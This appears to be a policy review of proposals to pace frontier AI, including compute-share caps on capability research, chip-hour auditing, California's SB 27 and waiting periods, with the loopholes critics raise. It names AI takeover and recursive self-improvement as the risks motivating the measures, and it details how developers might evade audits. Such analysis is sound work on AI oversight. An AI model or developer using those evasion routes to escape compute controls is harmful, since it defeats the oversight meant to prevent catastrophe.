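The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a much milder idea. Companies would promise to devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models scored 205 on Epoch AI's general capability index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. This trigger depends on capability, so more efficient training wouldn't weaken it. But companies could still use the other three quarters entirely for research, and ptd concedes that the promise is obviously not enough.

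### An account of every chip-hour

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could prove what its chips were doing. The company would keep a database of all the work its chips did, measured in chip-hours. Each entry would record who ran the job, when, and on what kind of chip. Research jobs would also list their code and data, and an entry for a model in use would show how much text it processed and whether any of that text was used for training. If an AI agent launched a job, the entry would point to the agent, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated work back to its start.

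The company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and have AI and human reviewers sort the jobs. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. This includes producing and filtering training data, and running the company's own AI agents to help with the research. Dean and Larsen admit that the definition leaves many borderline cases.

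They illustrate the result with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't make models more capable | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap applies to the first two rows together, which fall from 66 to 20 per cent.

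Every two weeks or so, the company would publish these shares, its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from the work it had classed as harmless. Dean and Larsen want companies to make these disclosures where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California already requires, then using financial filings or a dedicated law.

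Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand the pressure to cheat during a real slowdown. A company might do research on outside chips or classify it as something else, and both could happen gradually without anyone deciding to lie. The logs are also incomplete, because some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep transcripts of their work. With further measures, Dean and Larsen estimate that auditors could hold the error to about 6 per cent even against determined cheating. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20 per cent for research might actually be using 26 per cent, which is nearly a third more than its allowance but still far below the original 66 per cent.

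In a post of the same title on their group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on a more durable measure, such as MIRI's treaty with its limit of 16 chips. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any single detail.

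Their example moves most of the freed compute to customers. The economist Gan asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) whether the compute for extra safety research should come from customers instead. In Gan's model, taking it from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from an assumed 25 per cent to 14 per cent. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. This is weaker evidence against a research cap than it looks, because Gan's regulator has to meet a deadline for every capability, which leaves little room for the long delay that Larsen and Dean want.

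### California's SB 27

California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It would put a research cap and a waiting period into law. Its sponsors are state Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, but they have also written the most detailed criticism of it.

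The cap and the waiting period apply only to developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP and more than $1 billion a year in frontier research spending, including pay. Becker said this meant the five labs moving fastest, but Focal News reports no names. The main provisions are:

| Provision | Starts | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of compute for frontier research | April 2027 | The percentage |
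| Waiting period before new models may do research | April 2027 | The length |
| State power to slow progress in other ways or set a minimum share for safety | July 2027 | Which limits the state would choose |
| Independent checks on companies' compute reports | October 2028 | The cost |

The cap's effect depends heavily on the numbers left blank in the bill. A cap of 60 per cent would barely affect Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, but one of 15 per cent would cut its research by more than three quarters. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could gain a year or so, on a quite optimistic estimate. The legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), so it would have less than three months to fill in the numbers and pass the bill before the cap is due to begin.

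California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Before imposing its own limits, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Companies would have to report monthly on how they divide their compute, disclose what their best models can do, and survey employees about how much AI helps them.

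Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but says he wouldn't have done so a year earlier, because he would have feared that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that in less than a year AI could begin to improve itself without people. He lists supporters at OpenAI, including Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao. The pseudonymous commentator Roon likes parts of the bill but is less sure about it because he worries about caps set as a fraction of compute.

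### Waiting periods and Amodei's essays

Under SB 27, the waiting period starts when a developer last changes a frontier model's weights, so further training restarts it. During this period, the developer may train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research or use its output to improve training methods.

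Research can continue during the wait, but only with older models. The wait therefore slows research only a little while people do most of the work, and slows it more as AI takes over. Lifland and colleagues favor combining the wait with a cap, which has its strongest effect at the start.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, and argued that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that measures against the risks could keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation and lists Anthropic's voluntary steps. Mowshowitz's list of the five principles, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

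Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's objection applies to this training delay, since Anthropic's researchers can presumably spend the six weeks improving their methods.

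Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that models reach a dangerous level six generations after rapid self-improvement starts. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and the periods Amodei proposes for the law would add up to between 360 and 540 days. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because the older models would be doing research throughout.

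The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a different condition, that a company must release a model publicly before using it for its own research. Outsiders would then know what the company's researchers were working with. But a company in a hurry might release a model before it was safe to do so. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) fears that the incentives would be too perverse.

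### What the bill's supporters want changed

Lifland and colleagues are most worried about the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company could use such models for research without waiting, and perhaps without counting the work towards its cap. This matters more the faster algorithms improve. If California chose a wait of nine months, as the AI Futures Project suggested in August, and the compute needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold each year, a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match a nine-month-old model trained with 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If it fell 20-fold each year, the new model would match one trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

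According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models of 2026 are below 10^26, so a new small model might well be as good as the older large ones that the rule allows. With a wait of 90 days and a tenfold saving, the new model would match only an older model of 1.8 × 10^25. A shorter wait therefore makes the loophole less useful, but it also slows research less. Lifland and colleagues would remove or rewrite the exemption.

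The 10^25 FLOP threshold also affects which companies are covered, because only research on models above it counts towards the $1 billion. A company could avoid the rules by shifting its spending to smaller models. It could also let a start-up do the research. The start-up could use the large company's newest model immediately, outside the cap, and the results might get back to the large company.

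The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations. A company might divide its chip time equally between research in 16-bit arithmetic and customers' requests in 8-bit. If the chips perform twice as many operations per hour in 8-bit, research makes up half of the chip time but only a third of the operations. Dean and Larsen's chip-hours are harder to distort in this way, although someone still has to decide how many hours on an old chip equal one on a new chip.

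Independent checks do not begin until 18 months after the cap, and the regulator cannot audit companies before then. Members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, with one median forecast as early as May. If they are right, the checks will begin after the period in which they most want a slowdown. Only the attorney general could enforce the rules, through court orders and daily fines for each violation. Each fine could be as high as $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, but that percentage is also left blank.

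### Compared with a cluster limit

| Test | MIRI's limit of 16 chips | Cap on the research share | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is restrained | Anyone with a larger cluster | A few leading developers | The same developers |
| What inspectors must verify | That nobody is hiding a cluster | The purpose of each job at known companies | Which models do research |
| What makes the rule age | Better algorithms | Growth in the company's chips, and better algorithms | Better small models, if the rule exempts them |
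| Without other countries | Would restrain only those who joined | Can start in one state, but rivals may catch up | The same |

A research cap would not affect a hospital with three servers, or a start-up until it spends $1 billion a year. Mowshowitz uses this to answer the charge that such bills protect the largest companies, since those are the companies they restrict. However, the cap would preserve the ranking among the largest companies. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had almost three times as many chips as SpaceXAI, so an equal percentage cap would have given it almost three times the research allowance. The cap would also hurt a lab with few customers more than one with many, because the lab with few customers would have to rent out most of its chips or leave them idle.

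Inspectors would know which companies to visit, so they would have little need to search for small hidden sites, which is the hardest part of enforcing a cluster limit. A hundred secret chips would be about six times MIRI's limit but would add almost nothing to an allowance of 350,000. But inspectors would need to see much more inside each company. They may be able to tell training from inference with a power meter, but not whether an agent is writing software for a customer or improving the company's next model. Lifland points out that for a waiting period to work, auditors would also have to rule out hidden compute, because a company could run the forbidden model on it.

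A cap on the share of compute a company uses for research allows more research as the company's total compute grows. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 per cent reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total then grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's computing capacity recently did, its research compute would return to the old level in about 15 months. At the rate OpenAI grew in 2024 and 2025, it would take about ten months. Companies would also have an extra reason to buy chips, since under a 20 per cent cap they must add five to use one more for research. The state could lower the percentage at its quarterly reviews. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a fixed ceiling on a company's total research compute, which would not rise as the company grew, though better algorithms would still let researchers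 do more with the same compute.

California can act alone for now, but the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, and Newsweek notes that this could conflict with the new bills. China is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones on average, so a one-year slowdown in the United States could erase that lead. In August, Lifland and colleagues replied that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and fewer methods to steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but these effects wouldn't give them a reason to stop once they had caught up.

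Lifland (2026) accepts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a domestic slowdown is not enough. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead, and he criticises Amodei for saying little about international agreements. He proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without falling behind.
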